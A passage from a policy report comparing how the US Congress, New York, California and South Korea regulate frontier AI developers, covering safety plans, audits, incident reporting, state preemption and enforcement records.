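Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried to write that division into law. In June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to audits. According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), the draft mostly did not regulate deployers, but it addressed some everyday harms through heavier penalties for AI-enabled fraud and for impersonating government officials.

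The draft's plan to override state law caused most of the trouble. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving laws on the use of AI in place. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Such summaries matter to writers and to people worried about privacy, so a ban on regulating "development" would have removed some everyday protections as well. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far but, because of this clause, worse than nothing as written. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan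 AI regulation bill*).

On 23 July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they revised in November. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the July version. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- **Any frontier developer**, meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
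- **A large developer**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety plan, follow it, and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- **A very large developer**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also hire a government-licensed verification organisation that could inspect its records at any time.

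Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended spending thresholds like these, although the bill still uses computing power to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

If a verification organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for 90 days after a full written finding. A developer that ignored the order could face a penalty of $10 million a day. Because the secretary's power would explicitly cover internal use, American officials would avoid the argument about research that the AI Office now faces. But each very large developer would choose its own verification organisation, which risks the kind of conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before 2008. To address this, the sponsors propose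 a yearly report to Congress on whether these organisations are independent enough.

The bill is almost entirely about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents in which a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. If fraudsters used cloned voices to take $2,000 each from a million people, the $2 billion loss would not qualify because each theft would be a separate crime. The definition would also exclude the slow build-up of harms that worries Kasirzadeh.

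The July bill dropped the June draft's fraud penalties. Members of Congress were already addressing such problems in separate bills. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists bills on deceptive online advertisements and on AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

The FRONTIER Act would still connect the two kinds of harm, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports. They could also sue over violations for up to $1 million a day. An attorney general investigating a chatbot that had harmed teenagers could read the developer's audit and incident reports, and might notice the same fault in both. No other arrangement described here gives officials who handle everyday harms such direct access to information about catastrophic risks.

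In return, states could not add their own requirements on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. They would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI, and protections for children. The clause is narrower than the June one, though the summary includes no three-year limit.

It is less clear who would do the federal work. The June draft gave the job to CAISI, but the July bill gives it to a new under secretary of commerce. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that CAISI is short of money and talent, especially since Chris Fall and Paul Christiano left, but doubts that a new office in the same department would do any better. Even if a law sets a 72-hour deadline for referrals, the office needs competent staff to read them.

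The House has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which went to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has produced her own framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework would help consumers and companies only if it overrode state laws.

### New York and California

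Without waiting for Congress, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the states' stricter proposals failed and that those that passed mostly resemble what developers were already doing.

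New York has come closest of these governments to using a financial regulator to oversee AI. Its law places a frontier AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which New York created in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments. The department checks both that firms are financially sound and that they treat customers fairly, so it is an integrated regulator of the kind Britain abandoned in 2013. It has experience examining complicated companies, fining them heavily and dealing with Wall Street's skilled lawyers.

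The new office will deal only with large frontier developers. These developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office will not handle everyday AI harms. The attorney general, for example, enforces a separate law that requires AI companions to respond properly when users mention suicide. The department's superintendent will have to find time for AI catastrophes alongside bank failures and insurance complaints, which are more common. The law on frontier developers takes effect in January 2027, so there are no results yet. The FRONTIER Act is aimed partly at laws like this one.

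A New York City rule on everyday harms has been in force for longer, and its record is poor. Since 2023 it has required employers there to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's consumer department enforces it largely through complaints, which are a poor way to find hiring discrimination. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while his auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

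California has left most enforcement to its attorney general. Large developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue those that break the frontier AI law, for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general also enforces California's consumer protection laws, so the state has one enforcer for both catastrophic and everyday harms without having created a new agency.

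On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In October the European Commission had asked OpenAI for information about the same incident, a weaker step than a lawsuit. California's suit suggests that a prosecutor with a broad mandate can go to court without waiting for a specialist regulator to finish its inquiries. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a court may take years to decide it. An attorney general also has no laboratory to test what the next model can do.

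### South Korea's lead ministry

South Korea has gone furthest towards a single regulator. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and puts the Ministry of Science and ICT in charge of both very capable models and "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loans. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce the models' risks. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. The ministry can investigate violations and order companies to correct them. Other agencies, including the privacy regulator, keep their existing responsibilities, so the ministry does not handle all everyday harms.

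Companies face only weak penalties for ignoring the ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The ministry is also responsible for promoting the country's AI industry, and it may prefer that job to punishing the same companies. South Korea's law will be a useful test of whether one body can handle both kinds of harm, but only once the ministry has to enforce it against a company that objects.

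### Staff and enforcement so far

Most of these bodies have hardly begun to enforce anything, so their results cannot yet be compared. Their staff numbers are not directly comparable either, because the British figure counts technical specialists, while the EU figure includes people who write guidance and support the European AI industry.

| Body | Harms covered | Staff | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
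|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Catastrophic, plus the largest developers' own products | 145, including 38 on AI safety | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic; no formal investigation confirmed |
| EU national authorities | Mostly everyday | No total; about 2,000 authorities | Main high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Catastrophic, plus some crime | More than 100 technical staff | None; it has no enforcement powers |
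| US CAISI | Catastrophic | No figure | None; it tests by agreement |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Everyday | No separate figure for AI | Orders for information to seven chatbot companies; one earlier AI order cancelled |
| New York's frontier AI office | Catastrophic | No figure | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| California attorney general | Both | No separate figure for AI | Lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack |
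| South Korea's science ministry | Both | No separate figure for AI | No fines for at least the first year |
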